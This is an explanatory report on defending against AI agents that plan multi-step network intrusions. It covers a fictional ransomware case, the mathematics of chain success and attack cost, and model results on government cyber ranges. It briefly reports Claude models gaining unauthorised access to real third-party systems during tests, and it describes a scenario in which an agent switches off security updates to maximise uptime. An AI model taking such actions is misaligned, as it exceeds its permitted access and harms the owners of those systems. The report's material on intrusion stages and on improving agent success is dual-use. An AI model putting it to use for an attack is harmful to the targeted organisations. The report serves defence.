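# Defending against AI agents that plan multi-step operations when model capability keeps rising

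## Agents, intrusions and what a defender can change

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model pursues a task over many steps. It acts through software tools, receives the result, and chooses its next action. Businesses use agents to write code, process invoices and answer customers. Agents can also help someone break into a computer network, because a break-in is a long task made of small steps, most of which depend on what the previous step revealed. Defenders developed their methods against human intruders, who need training, sleep and payment. Agents make attackers less constrained by these needs, and the constraints weaken further as models improve.

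### Model, harness, tool

The model inside an agent is nearly always a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. On its own it answers one prompt and stops, and it keeps no memory between calls. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, provides the other functions an agent needs. According to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, the harness calls the model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, and determines when to stop. A tool is anything that lets the model interact with outside systems, such as a web search, a database, an email account or a command line. The model only writes a request to use the tool. The harness executes the request and adds the result to the text the model receives in the next call.

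An agent can be described by the shorthand "agent = model + harness", though Hugging Face admits that the vocabulary is not settled. Some engineers call the model's instructions and tool descriptions "scaffolding" and treat them as separate from the harness, while others use "harness" for everything except the model. The wider usage suits a defender better because an intruder's agent includes all of these parts.

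Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) illustrates the loop with an expense claim. A user asks the agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent plans the steps (read each photo, find the amount and the vendor, pick a category, submit) and starts on them. Then the company's system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent finds that it lacks the cap amount, asks whether it may fetch the expense policy from the shared drive, and revises its plan with what it learns. It does this without a script for rejected hotel bills. An agent inside an unfamiliar network meets similar obstacles and can handle them the same way.

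What an agent can accomplish therefore depends on the whole assembly. "Capability" means what a model can do with its harness and computing budget, regardless of what it is permitted to do. A better model in an unchanged harness makes a different agent, but the old harness sometimes holds the new model back. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) warns that harnesses encode assumptions about what the model cannot do alone, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. "Authority" is separate from capability and means the actions an agent is technically able to perform with the permissions and credentials it can reach.

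### How an intrusion unfolds

Pellworth Supplies is a fictional company that sells plumbing parts to builders and employs eighty people. Its web server takes orders from the public, and its staff work on laptops. A directory of accounts records who works there, checks their passwords and controls what each person can open. A customer database holds names, addresses and payment histories, and a storage machine in the same office keeps the backups.

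An intruder first needs a way in. One way is through a vulnerability, a weakness in software that an attacker can use to gain access. The code used to do this is called an exploit. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, a May 2025 assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), uses the term "zero-day exploit" when no fix exists yet. A fix for the vulnerability in Pellworth's web shop came out three weeks ago, but nobody has installed it. The intruder could also have got in if a sales clerk had typed her password into a fake login page.

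The intruder now controls one machine and knows almost nothing about the others, so it checks which machines respond, which accounts exist and where the valuable data might be. On the web server it finds a password that a contractor left in a settings file. The password gives the intruder more privileges because it belongs to a maintenance account with wider rights than the web server's own. The same account also works on the staff laptops, so the intruder moves from machine to machine until it reaches the laptop of Pellworth's only IT administrator, who has a session open on the directory. Whoever controls the directory can open nearly everything in the company. The intruder quickly copies the customer database out, deletes the backups and encrypts what remains, and Pellworth receives a ransom demand.

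Defenders have standard names for these stages. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a catalogue called ATT&CK that sorts intruders' behaviour by purpose. Its names for the stages at Pellworth are initial access, discovery, privilege escalation, lateral movement, exfiltration and impact. The full list for company networks now has fifteen entries, because the release described in MITRE's *Updates* (2026) split the old entry for evading defences into two, one for hiding from the defender and one for breaking the defender's instruments. Real intrusions skip some stages and repeat others.

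The stages of an intrusion depend on one another. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), written by three analysts at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, bases a method of defence on this. The paper describes an intrusion as a "kill chain" of seven phases: reconnaissance, weaponization (packing an exploit together with remote-control software), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. An intruder has to complete every phase, so a defender who blocks any one of them stops the attempt. Pellworth could have done this by installing the fix or by giving the maintenance account no rights on laptops. Keeping a copy of its backups where no directory account could delete them would not have stopped the theft, but it would have greatly weakened the ransom demand.

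Blocking one phase ends that attempt but may not end the campaign. In Hutchins and colleagues' worked example, one group tries three times in seven months. In December the defenders block the delivery. In March the group returns with the same exploit but new packaging and a new delivery route. The December defences miss both, but a mitigation elsewhere in the chain stops the attempt. The method handles such changes by having defenders learn from each attempt, and it depends on two features of the intruders of that period. They had to reuse tools and infrastructure to keep intrusions economical, which gave defenders something to recognise, and once inside, they needed a person with "hands on the keyboard" to direct the intrusion.

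An agent weakens both supports because it can write new code during an operation and direct its own work. Events in 2026 made out of date a May 2025 forecast in which NCSC judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely before 2027 and expected skilled people to remain in the loop.

### Capability, intent and opportunity

Threat analysts have long broken a threat into factors, and the habit is useful here because a defender has very unequal influence over them. Greenhough (2016), in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces it to a 1958 paper on Cold War disarmament by J. David Singer, who wrote:

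Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

Threat is the product of capability and intent, so reducing either to zero removes it. Singer wanted to reduce capability by moving weapons into United Nations custody. Greenhough points out that the Soviet threat eventually disappeared because the intent did.

Computer security uses a version with a third factor. Michael Cloppert, one of the kill-chain authors, wrote in an article for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, that a threat consists of intent, opportunity and capability, which correspond to the detective's motive, opportunity and means. SANS course material from March 2026 still defines threat intelligence by the same three terms. GICHD, the Geneva demining centre, also uses them in its *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide* for people who clear improvised bombs.

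Cloppert says defenders cannot influence an adversary's intent. He attributes capability to the adversary's skills and resources, and organisations have little control over those either, because attackers choose their own models. The remaining factor is opportunity, which Cloppert defines narrowly as timing and what the adversary knows about the target. He puts flaws and exposure in a separate category, "vulnerability", which he considers the part that organisations can reduce. His examples are least privilege (giving each account only the rights its work requires) and segmentation (dividing a network so that machines can reach only what they need). Other writers combine opportunity and vulnerability. A SecurityWeek columnist uses the same triangle of intent, capability and opportunity, and observes that defenders create the opportunity themselves by deploying vulnerable systems.

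The broad sense of opportunity is more practical. It covers the exposed systems, usable credentials, flaws and unmonitored time that let a capable actor succeed. Everything that went wrong at Pellworth falls under it, and Pellworth could have changed all of it. Official advice on AI-assisted attacks takes a similar approach. The first of five urgent steps in *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity*, from the NI Cyber Security Centre in Northern Ireland, is to put fewer systems and services online. Cloppert also holds that an organisation can do little about impact, the damage that follows when defences fail. That seems too pessimistic, because a company with backups the intruder can't reach loses days when it might otherwise have lost the business.

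However, the three factors are less separate than the triangle suggests. Cyber Prep, a MITRE threat-assessment method, counts opportunity as part of capability, because a flaw gives attackers an opportunity only if they can find it. If an agent becomes able to find a flaw that nobody could find before, attackers gain an opportunity even though Pellworth has changed nothing. So a company can reduce the opportunities it gives attackers and still see them increase again as models improve.

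Singer's formula, extended to three factors, treats threat as a product, so if capability rises tenfold, opportunity must fall to a tenth to keep the threat constant, and then fall again after the next model. If one factor is zero, the threat stays at zero however much the others grow. Nobody measures these factors in units, and the formula is only an aid to thought, but it suggests that closing a route completely is more effective against an adversary with growing capability than making the route tedious.

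### The offender as given

Criminologists argued over a similar choice for decades. Most theories of crime were about why some people become offenders, which is hard to establish and harder to change. *Opportunity Makes the Thief* (Felson and Clarke, 1998), a paper for the British Home Office, brought together the work of researchers who had set that question aside. One strand, the routine activity approach, "took the likely offender as given and focused on the other elements", which were a suitable target and the absence of anyone who might intervene. It could explain how crime rose even when the number of criminals did not. Felson and Clarke report that the best predictor of annual burglary rates was the weight of the smallest television set on sale that year.

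Critics replied that reducing opportunity merely moves crime around, because thieves who find one door locked will try the next. Clarke, looking back in 2012, describes evidence for both sides. When England required steering-column locks on new cars only, thieves turned to older cars. When Germany required them on all cars, thefts fell at once and stayed down. He also cites a review of 102 prevention projects, in which 68 showed no displacement and the others never showed complete displacement.

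The German result is encouraging for Pellworth, but the English one is a warning, because fixing the web server while leaving the maintenance password unsecured is like fitting locks only to new cars. The review should be read more cautiously because its offenders were human, and many of the measures that Felson and Clarke recommend work by making a crime seem harder or riskier to the person considering it. An agent that can try every way in with little effort may well be displaced more often than a car thief.

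### Whose agent it is

The obvious case is an agent run by an attacker. The attacker chooses a model and a harness, pays for the computing, and directs the agent at Pellworth alone or at ten thousand companies including Pellworth.

Pellworth may also deploy its own agent, say one that reads suppliers' emails, compares quotes and approves purchases. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes how such a deployment could go wrong. In its scenario, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only on the day of installation. A malicious actor then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all the agent's permissions, including those to change contracts and approve payments.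 The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy".

An agent can also cause harm without any outsider being involved. In another of the Australian Cyber Security Centre's examples, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime switches off security updates because they require restarts. Both examples are scenarios, not incident reports, but neither requires anything unusual. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) argues that training the model better is not enough. It compares relying on training to hoping for software that is always helpful and harmless, which fifty years of computer security have shown to be a poor plan, and it prefers fixed limits in the system around the model. Pellworth has more control over its own agent than it has in any other case, because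 it decides what authority the agent gets. But it might not decide which model the agent runs on, and the supplier can switch to a more capable one while the permissions stay the same.

Someone else's agent can also enter a defender's systems by mistake. Anthropic has published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to third parties' real systems during what were meant to be cybersecurity tests. Nobody had set out to attack those organisations. Under Singer's formula, zero intent means zero threat. That is roughly right for a missile but wrong for an agent, because a capable agent that is mistaken about where it is can complete the same steps as a hostile one.

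Intent thus differs in all these cases, and Pellworth controls little of it. But all the agents can use only the routes, credentials, flaws and unwatched hours they find. It is prudent to assume that they will be at least as capable as the best agents now known, and more capable later. This assumption is called "capability as given" below, and it turns the old triangle into a design problem. What should Pellworth build if capability keeps growing and Pellworth cannot limit it?

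## How an agent works through a system it has not seen before

An agent that has just taken over Pellworth's web server has to discover the rest of the network. It repeatedly observes something, adds it to its picture of the system, forms a hypothesis about what might work, chooses a subgoal, acts, and uses the result to revise the picture. An intrusion can take dozens of steps, each building on earlier ones, so its outcome depends on how well the agent sustains this process. A small improvement at each step can make an operation that would almost certainly have failed likely to succeed.

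### The loop at Pellworth

Suppose the agent has found the contractor's password and seen that other machines respond. It infers that some of them are staff laptops and guesses that the contractor's account can log in to those too. To test the guess, it needs a small subgoal, such as trying the account on one laptop. If the login fails, the agent has to work out why, because its next step depends on the cause. The account may have no rights on any laptop, or that one laptop may have unusual settings.

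Decision theorists call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process. The actor cannot see the true state of the world, so it keeps an estimate, called a "belief state", and updates it after every observation. It takes some actions mainly to gain information. *Staying on the Attack Path* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to penetration testing, in which someone attacks a system with its owner's permission to find the weaknesses. The agent cannot see the network's layout, services or firewall rules before probing for them. The paper separates the agent's goal, such as control of the directory, from an "intent", which is a commitment to explore one direction based on facts the agent has already established. A good agent keeps its goal but drops the intent when the login to the laptop fails.

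A fixed script can adjust much less, because it runs commands in the order its author wrote them and branches only where the author foresaw a choice. A worm, a program that copies itself between machines, usually has the same limitation because its author picks the flaws it will use before releasing it. If Pellworth has fixed those flaws, the worm will fail there every time, whereas an agent can look for the contractor's password instead. Worms are still faster and cost almost nothing per machine, and an agent can write a script when a step needs repeating on eighty laptops. Older planning software falls in between. It can assemble its own sequence of actions, but Wang and colleagues point out that it depends on predefined actions and rules, and it stalls on a system those rules do not describe.

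### Where agents get lost

An unfamiliar system can be hard to work through even when each step is simple. Most paths lead nowhere, and a dead end often looks like a path that needs a little more work. Results can be misleading, since a machine that does not answer may be switched off or behind a firewall. A detail that seemed trivial at first, such as the name of a backup account, can become important a hundred commands later.

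*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines 200 failed runs, 40 from each of five penetration-testing agents. In 42% of them, the agent had the right idea but lacked a tool, used one wrongly or misread its output. The other 58% were failures of planning and memory. Agents forgot facts they had found earlier (18%), committed too soon to one path (16%), kept exploring without acting on what they knew (12%), or completed separate stages but failed to connect them (12%). Better tools would have resolved 68% of the failures on web challenges of one to three steps. But on a simulated Windows network of five machines, where success takes a chain of five to ten steps, 79% of failures would have persisted regardless of the tools.

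An agent can forget what it found earlier because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and a long run produces more output than fits. The harness then has to cut or condense older material, and may lose a password found at the start. Even when everything fits, the model may give too little weight to an early fact among pages of failed commands. *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025) reports the same loss of context in penetration-testing agents of several designs, along with looping and misuse of tools.

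A model's own mistakes can also lead it to make more. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separated planning (deciding which steps to take) from execution (carrying them out) with a simple task. The researchers gave models a dictionary of words and numbers, told them at each turn which word to look up, and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best in this experiment fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The researchers then planted wrong answers in the record of the model's earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the model made, and larger models were no less affected. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect. One of them, GPT-5, could already execute more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

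### What keeps an agent on course

One remedy for forgetting is to store the agent's findings outside the model. The system that Wang and colleagues built keeps verified facts in a database that the agent can add to but not rewrite, and every new line of exploration has to start from recorded facts. Another component uses past cases to suggest promising directions. The agent solved the same set of tasks without this component, but using it cut the number of rounds on successful tasks by about 33% at medium difficulty and 48% on hard tasks. A simpler method is compaction, in which the model summarizes earlier turns and the harness replaces the original text with the summary.

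An agent's ability to judge when to give up on a path matters as much as its ability to remember the path. Deng and colleagues found that most planning failures occurred because agents could not tell whether a path needed three more steps or thirty. When they gave agents a running estimate of difficulty, the rate of planning and memory failures fell from 58% to 27%, while the rate of tool failures stayed the same.

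An agent can sometimes test an idea where mistakes do no harm. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that tests models before release, describes a case in which OpenAI's model found a possible way for an app to alter text messages on a phone without the necessary permission. The model tested the method on its own databases and confirmed that it worked before touching the target message. An intruder's agent that rehearses this way makes fewer failed attempts on the victim's machines, so the defender has less to notice.

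Tools matter most on short tasks. In the study by Deng and colleagues, adding missing tool instructions to one agent raised its completion of web challenges from 27% to 38%. A model that can write its own programs depends less on such help, so a missing tool no longer has to end an attempt. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system and wrote the exploit itself.

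Several agents can also divide the work. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a coding product in which a lead agent assigns tasks to other agents that work in parallel and coordinate with one another. At Pellworth, one agent could study the web server while others examined the laptops and the storage machine. Coordination is the weak point, because agents that message each other directly can overload one another or act on conflicting information. Wang and colleagues have their agents communicate only through the shared record of facts, so a password that one agent finds is available to all of them. Each agent also records what it is exploring so that the others can look elsewhere.

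This ability depends on both the harness and the model. Deng and colleagues ran the same five agents on successive models. The agents completed between 27% and 39% of the web challenges with GPT-4o, and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5. Every agent improved and the differences between them shrank, which suggests that many harness features had compensated for the weaknesses of one generation of models. Deng and colleagues expected planning failures to persist as models improved, but later evidence counts against this. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in March 2026 that older models had gained little from longer runs because they struggled to track the state of a task, recover from failures and plan far ahead. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models released since November 2025 could make good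 use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Older and newer models had the same type of harness, so the models themselves probably account for much of the difference.

### The arithmetic of a long chain

Suppose an operation has n steps, the agent completes each one with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single failure ends the operation. The probability of completing the whole chain is p multiplied by itself n times:

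Chain success = pⁿ

Sinha and colleagues rearrange the formula to show that an agent can complete a chain of ln(s)/ln(p) steps with probability s. When s is 0.5 and p is close to 1, this length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, 1 − p. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of chain that the agent completes half the time.

The table uses 32 steps because AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, has that many. The final column assumes each attempt costs $50.

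| Success per step | Chain length at even odds | Success over 32 steps | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 steps | 3.4% | about $1,460 |
| 95% | about 14 steps | 19.4% | about $260 |
| 99% | about 69 steps | 72.5% | about $69 |

An agent that succeeds at 90% of single steps will nearly always fail to complete 32 in a row, while one that succeeds at 99% will usually complete them. The same formula can be used to estimate a rough per-step success rate from whole-network results. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, which corresponds to about 96.3% per step. AISI later reported that a newer version of the same model succeeded in six of ten, which corresponds to about 98.4%. If the formula held exactly, a gain of two percentage points per step would have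 been enough to double the completion rate, but ten attempts are too few to take these percentages literally.

### Retries and restarts

A failed step seldom has to end an operation. If the agent may try each step up to r times and the tries are independent, the step fails only when every try fails, which happens with probability (1 − p)ʳ. The formula for the chain becomes:

Chain success with retries = (1 − (1 − p)ʳ)ⁿ

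Retries can make an unreliable agent much more likely to finish a long operation. An agent that succeeds on 60% of its tries would complete 32 steps about once in 12 million attempts if it had only one try per step. With three tries per step, each step succeeds 93.6% of the time and the chain about 12% of the time. With five tries, the figures are 99.0% and 72%, about the same as for an agent that gets 99% of steps right the first time. Retries don't help with a step that the agent has no chance of completing.

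An attacker can also restart the whole operation. If each attempt has a 3.4% chance of success, twenty independent attempts give about an even chance of at least one success. Most attempts fail early, so all twenty together take around 190 tries at individual steps. If the same agent, which has a 90% success rate per step, can instead retry each failed step once, that rate rises to 99%. The operation then succeeds 72% of the time, and a completed run takes only about 35 tries. Retrying a failed step is far more efficient than restarting because the agent keeps its progress.

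Tests on real models show a similar pattern. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). On two sets of questions that needed no tools, splitting the budget raised the success rate by 19 and 28 percentage points. On software and mathematics tasks, where the agent works in an environment that keeps its changes, the gain was only 3 to 6 points. Newer models also gained less from splitting than older ones, and a few did better with one long run. Network intrusion resembles the software tasks because an agent that restarts would lose control of the machines it had already taken over.

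### What a success costs

Let each attempt cost c and succeed with probability q, and suppose that the attacker repeats the attempt until one succeeds. The attacker always pays for the first attempt. With probability 1 − q it fails, and the attacker is back at the start with the same expected cost ahead. So the expected cost E satisfies E = c + (1 − q)E, which simplifies to:

Expected cost per success = c / q

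At $50 an attempt, the agent with a 3.4% chance of success costs about $1,460 per success, roughly 21 times as much as the $69 for the agent with a 72.5% chance. The $50 is an assumption, but not an excessive one. AISI paid about $10 on average for runs limited to 50 million tokens, and less than $60 for the most expensive.

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposed this measure because a low success rate can hide an affordable attack. An attacker who can make unlimited attempts cares about the price of one success, and a 3.4% success rate is no obstacle if the stolen data sells for $10,000. In *Offense at Scale*, the firm argues that most defences have relied on "attacker scarcity", the assumption that sophisticated operations need rare expertise and a lot of time. At $69 per operation, cost does little to limit how many targets an attacker can pursue.

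The cost per success also depends on when the attacker gives up. With a very small budget, almost no run succeeds, so each success is expensive. A larger budget lowers the cost at first, but beyond some point the cost rises again because the extra money goes mostly to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake or is following a useless path. AISI and Irregular found this dip in their data, and also found that success rates rise by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubles. If a doubling adds five points, going from 5% to 10% leaves the cost per success about the same, but going from 40% to 45% nearly doubles the total cost for one-eighth more successes. An attacker trying to save money would stop early and try another company, while one who wanted Pellworth in particular might keep paying.

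Longer operations need more computing per attempt and fail more often. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the computing an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

### Where the formulas mislead

Real steps vary in difficulty and are not independent, which an average success rate can hide. Suppose an attacker's agent succeeds on 99% of steps in poorly kept networks and 81% in well-kept ones, and half of the companies it attacks fall into each group. Its average is 90%, and the formula gives a chain success of 3.4%. But the agent completes 72.5% of operations in the poorly kept networks and almost none in the others, or about 36% overall. A defender therefore learns much more from knowing which group the company belongs to than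 from the average.

Retries are also less independent than the formula assumes. If an agent fails because it does not understand a system, it will probably fail again for the same reason. METR, a research organisation that measures AI agents against the time people need for the same tasks, has run many agents several times on each task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were either all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. In tests by McFadyen and colleagues, most unsolved runs on three sets of tasks ended because the model kept giving similar answers, not because it ran out of tokens. In the extreme case, where a 60% success rate means that the agent can always do 60% of steps and can never do the rest, five tries at a step are no more likely to succeed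 than one.

This objection matters less to the cost formula when the attacker has many targets. Someone who attacks each of a thousand companies once pays c/q per success on average, even if all the successes come from the same few weak companies. The average can be badly wrong for a single company. If the agent cannot get past some step at Pellworth, every further attempt costs money and gains nothing.

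Researchers also disagree about whether an agent's risk of failure stays constant through a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that it does, which would give each agent a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This is the chain formula in continuous form, and it implies that the length an agent can manage with 80% reliability is about a third of its half-life. In 2026 Ord concluded instead that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao shows that the usual data cannot settle the question, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant risk, produces the same apparent decline. Agents fail the hard tasks early, so the tasks still in progress are mostly easy.

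In four experiments with two openly available models, Zhao also found that asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the opening steps, which were the same in both versions. A success rate measured on short exercises may therefore overstate how well an agent performs in a long operation. However, the exercises were artificial and much of the effect came from the longer lists of material in the instructions, so the effect may be smaller or larger when a model works through a network.

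Alternative routes, however, raise the agent's chance of success. If there are two independent ways past a stage, with success probabilities a and b, the agent fails only when both fail, so its chance of getting past is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). At Pellworth the two ways might be the unfixed web shop and the sales clerk's password. If they work 60% and 50% of the time, the agent gets in 80% of the time, and fixing the web shop only lowers that to 50%. Some routes are also shorter than the one the defender has in mind. At 90% per step, a chain of five steps succeeds 59% of the time, compared with 3.4% for a chain of 32.

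Defenders may not know all the routes an agent could take through their systems. When AISI used models to look for weaknesses in its own systems, one found a chain of five steps that let an ordinary user reach other people's data. The search cost less than £150, and the institute's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the path. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models found routes that the network's designers had not intended. A defender who counts the steps only on known routes will therefore tend to overestimate how hard the operation is.

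Failed tries also leave traces, which the retry formula doesn't account for. An agent with a 60% success rate per try that completes all 32 steps will have failed about 20 times. If each failure had a one-in-twenty chance of setting off an alarm that ended the operation, the 72% success rate with five tries would drop to about 27%. An alarm would also make later attempts harder, because Pellworth could change the contractor's password and fix the web shop. The Last Ones had no active defenders, and AISI did not penalise models for actions that would have triggered alerts, so the completion rates measured there apply to an unmonitored network.

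## What tests show about the growth of this ability

AISI has measured the hacking ability of AI models since 2023 and has repeatedly needed harder tests as the models improved. It started by questioning chatbots, then moved on to "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. It later built cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. In April 2026 AISI reported that the best models two years earlier could barely complete beginners' capture the flag exercises, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level ones 73% of the time. No model had completed an expert-level exercise before April 2025. But each capture the flag exercise tests a single skill, so even a perfect score would not show whether an agent can sustain a long operation.

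### Ranges with a designed path

The Last Ones, the 32-step range, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections, according to the AI news site The Decoder. The agent starts with access to the network but no credentials, and must copy sensitive data out of a protected database. McFadyen and colleagues describe nine milestones along the way. To reach them, the agent has to explore the network, steal credentials, move between machines and work out how unfamiliar programs function. AISI designed this path, which would take an expert about 20 hours.

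AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview completed three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. The three complete runs account for much of the difference, because the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps. Mythos Preview therefore got only slightly further than Opus 4.6 in a typical failed run, and its main advantage was that it sometimes got past the steps that had stopped every earlier model.

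AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* warns, based on the newer Mythos Preview version's six completions, that capability can jump notably without a new release. A model's name is therefore a poor guide to an agent's ability.

Reports differ on how often OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the range. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* both give AISI's initial figure of two completions in ten attempts. AISI's later post replaces that figure with three in ten. The difference hardly matters statistically. With ten attempts, a true success rate between about 7% and 65% could plausibly produce three completions, and one between 26% and 88% could produce six. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, but the results do establish that models went from never finishing the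 range to finishing it regularly.

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections, so the failure is little evidence about its skill with industrial machinery. GPT-5.5 also failed to complete the range. The newer Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts.

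### How fast the ability is growing

Two ranges are too few to establish a trend, so AISI estimates the rate of progress from a larger set of short tasks. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task would take a human expert if the model can complete it with a given reliability. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 16-minute tasks 80% of the time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

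In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, which would nearly triple it in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which would mean almost sixfold growth in a year. Leaving out any single model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's data on software tasks, a related but broader skill, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

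Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell by how much, because its tasks had become too easy. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 did the same with five of them. AISI limits the tokens models can use partly because, without a limit, they succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon.

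The exact doubling time is also uncertain because AISI timed experts on little more than a third of the tasks and relied on their guesses for the rest. It has few timings for the longest tasks. Even so, AISI found rapid growth whichever models and methods it used.

### A range without a planted route

AISI needed a harder range. It spent five months designing, building and securing its next one, Zero Energy, and expected it to stay difficult for some time, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to the abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network had gone through threat modelling, in which designers work out how someone might attack, and a review of its security design. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models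 crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the American security company SpecterOps helped build the range and the NCSC helped with the review.

Several of the range's controls address what went wrong at Pellworth. Zero Energy has separate directories for its corporate, management and research systems, while Pellworth has only one, so an intruder who takes over one of Zero Energy's directories does not automatically control the others. It has a dedicated workstation for the work that Pellworth's administrator does on an ordinary laptop. It also signs or encrypts internal traffic and runs endpoint protection, which is software on each machine that looks for and blocks malicious activity.

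The agent started on a machine connected to the network but had no network account. AISI gave it no guidance beyond its goal, which was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section and prove it by recovering the stored form of the main administrator's password. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run. An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

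| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Every run succeeded, so the median cost of $168 is also the typical cost per success, two-fifths of the figure for its immediate predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The five months that some news coverage compared with the five-hour run is the time people took to build the test, as Thesis9 points out. Nobody has published a time for human attackers on the same range.

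The models also used methods that AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Zorz, citing the technical report, writes that the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined findings from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools.

A range measures something different when it has no planted route. In The Last Ones, the designers built a route from weaknesses they understood, and the agent has to recognise each weakness and use them in a workable order. In Zero Energy, the designers had tried to leave no way in, so the agent had to discover whether a route existed at all and could not rely on every obstacle having an intended answer. Its success is therefore also evidence about the defence, because security specialists had designed and reviewed the network and still missed routes that a model could find in a day or so.

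Failure is harder to interpret on such a range. If every model had failed, testers couldn't have told whether the network was secure or the models were too weak. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures can count against that model only because the two Astra models found a way in. Even so, AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

Zero Energy also has no fixed number of steps, so nobody can convert the results into a success rate per step as with The Last Ones. AISI cannot put a precise number on how much harder the new range is. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would do so about one time in twenty. The runs are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably break into Zero Energy, but because they all took place on that one network, they are much weaker evidence about how many other well-designed networks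 it could break into.

### Tests on real software

The designers of a simulated network decide how to configure and connect the real software in it. Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark instead has models directly attack current, off-the-shelf software and devices. Each of its 226 challenges sets a security objective that the evaluators can verify, and none has a planted flaw. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%).

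Irregular groups the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions were not very accurate. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges (17%) than on Easy ones (14%). Neither model solved any challenges in the top group, Elite. Apart from the Elite result, the differences between groups are less reliable than the improvement in the total.

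Some solutions would not work against an ordinary installation. In one, GPT-6 Astra found a new flaw in the part of a common browser that runs web pages' code, but the test ran with the browser's sandbox, which normally confines such code, switched off. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

CyScenarioBench, a benchmark from Irregular, tests whether a model can complete a multi-stage operation, including planning and recovering from setbacks. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios.

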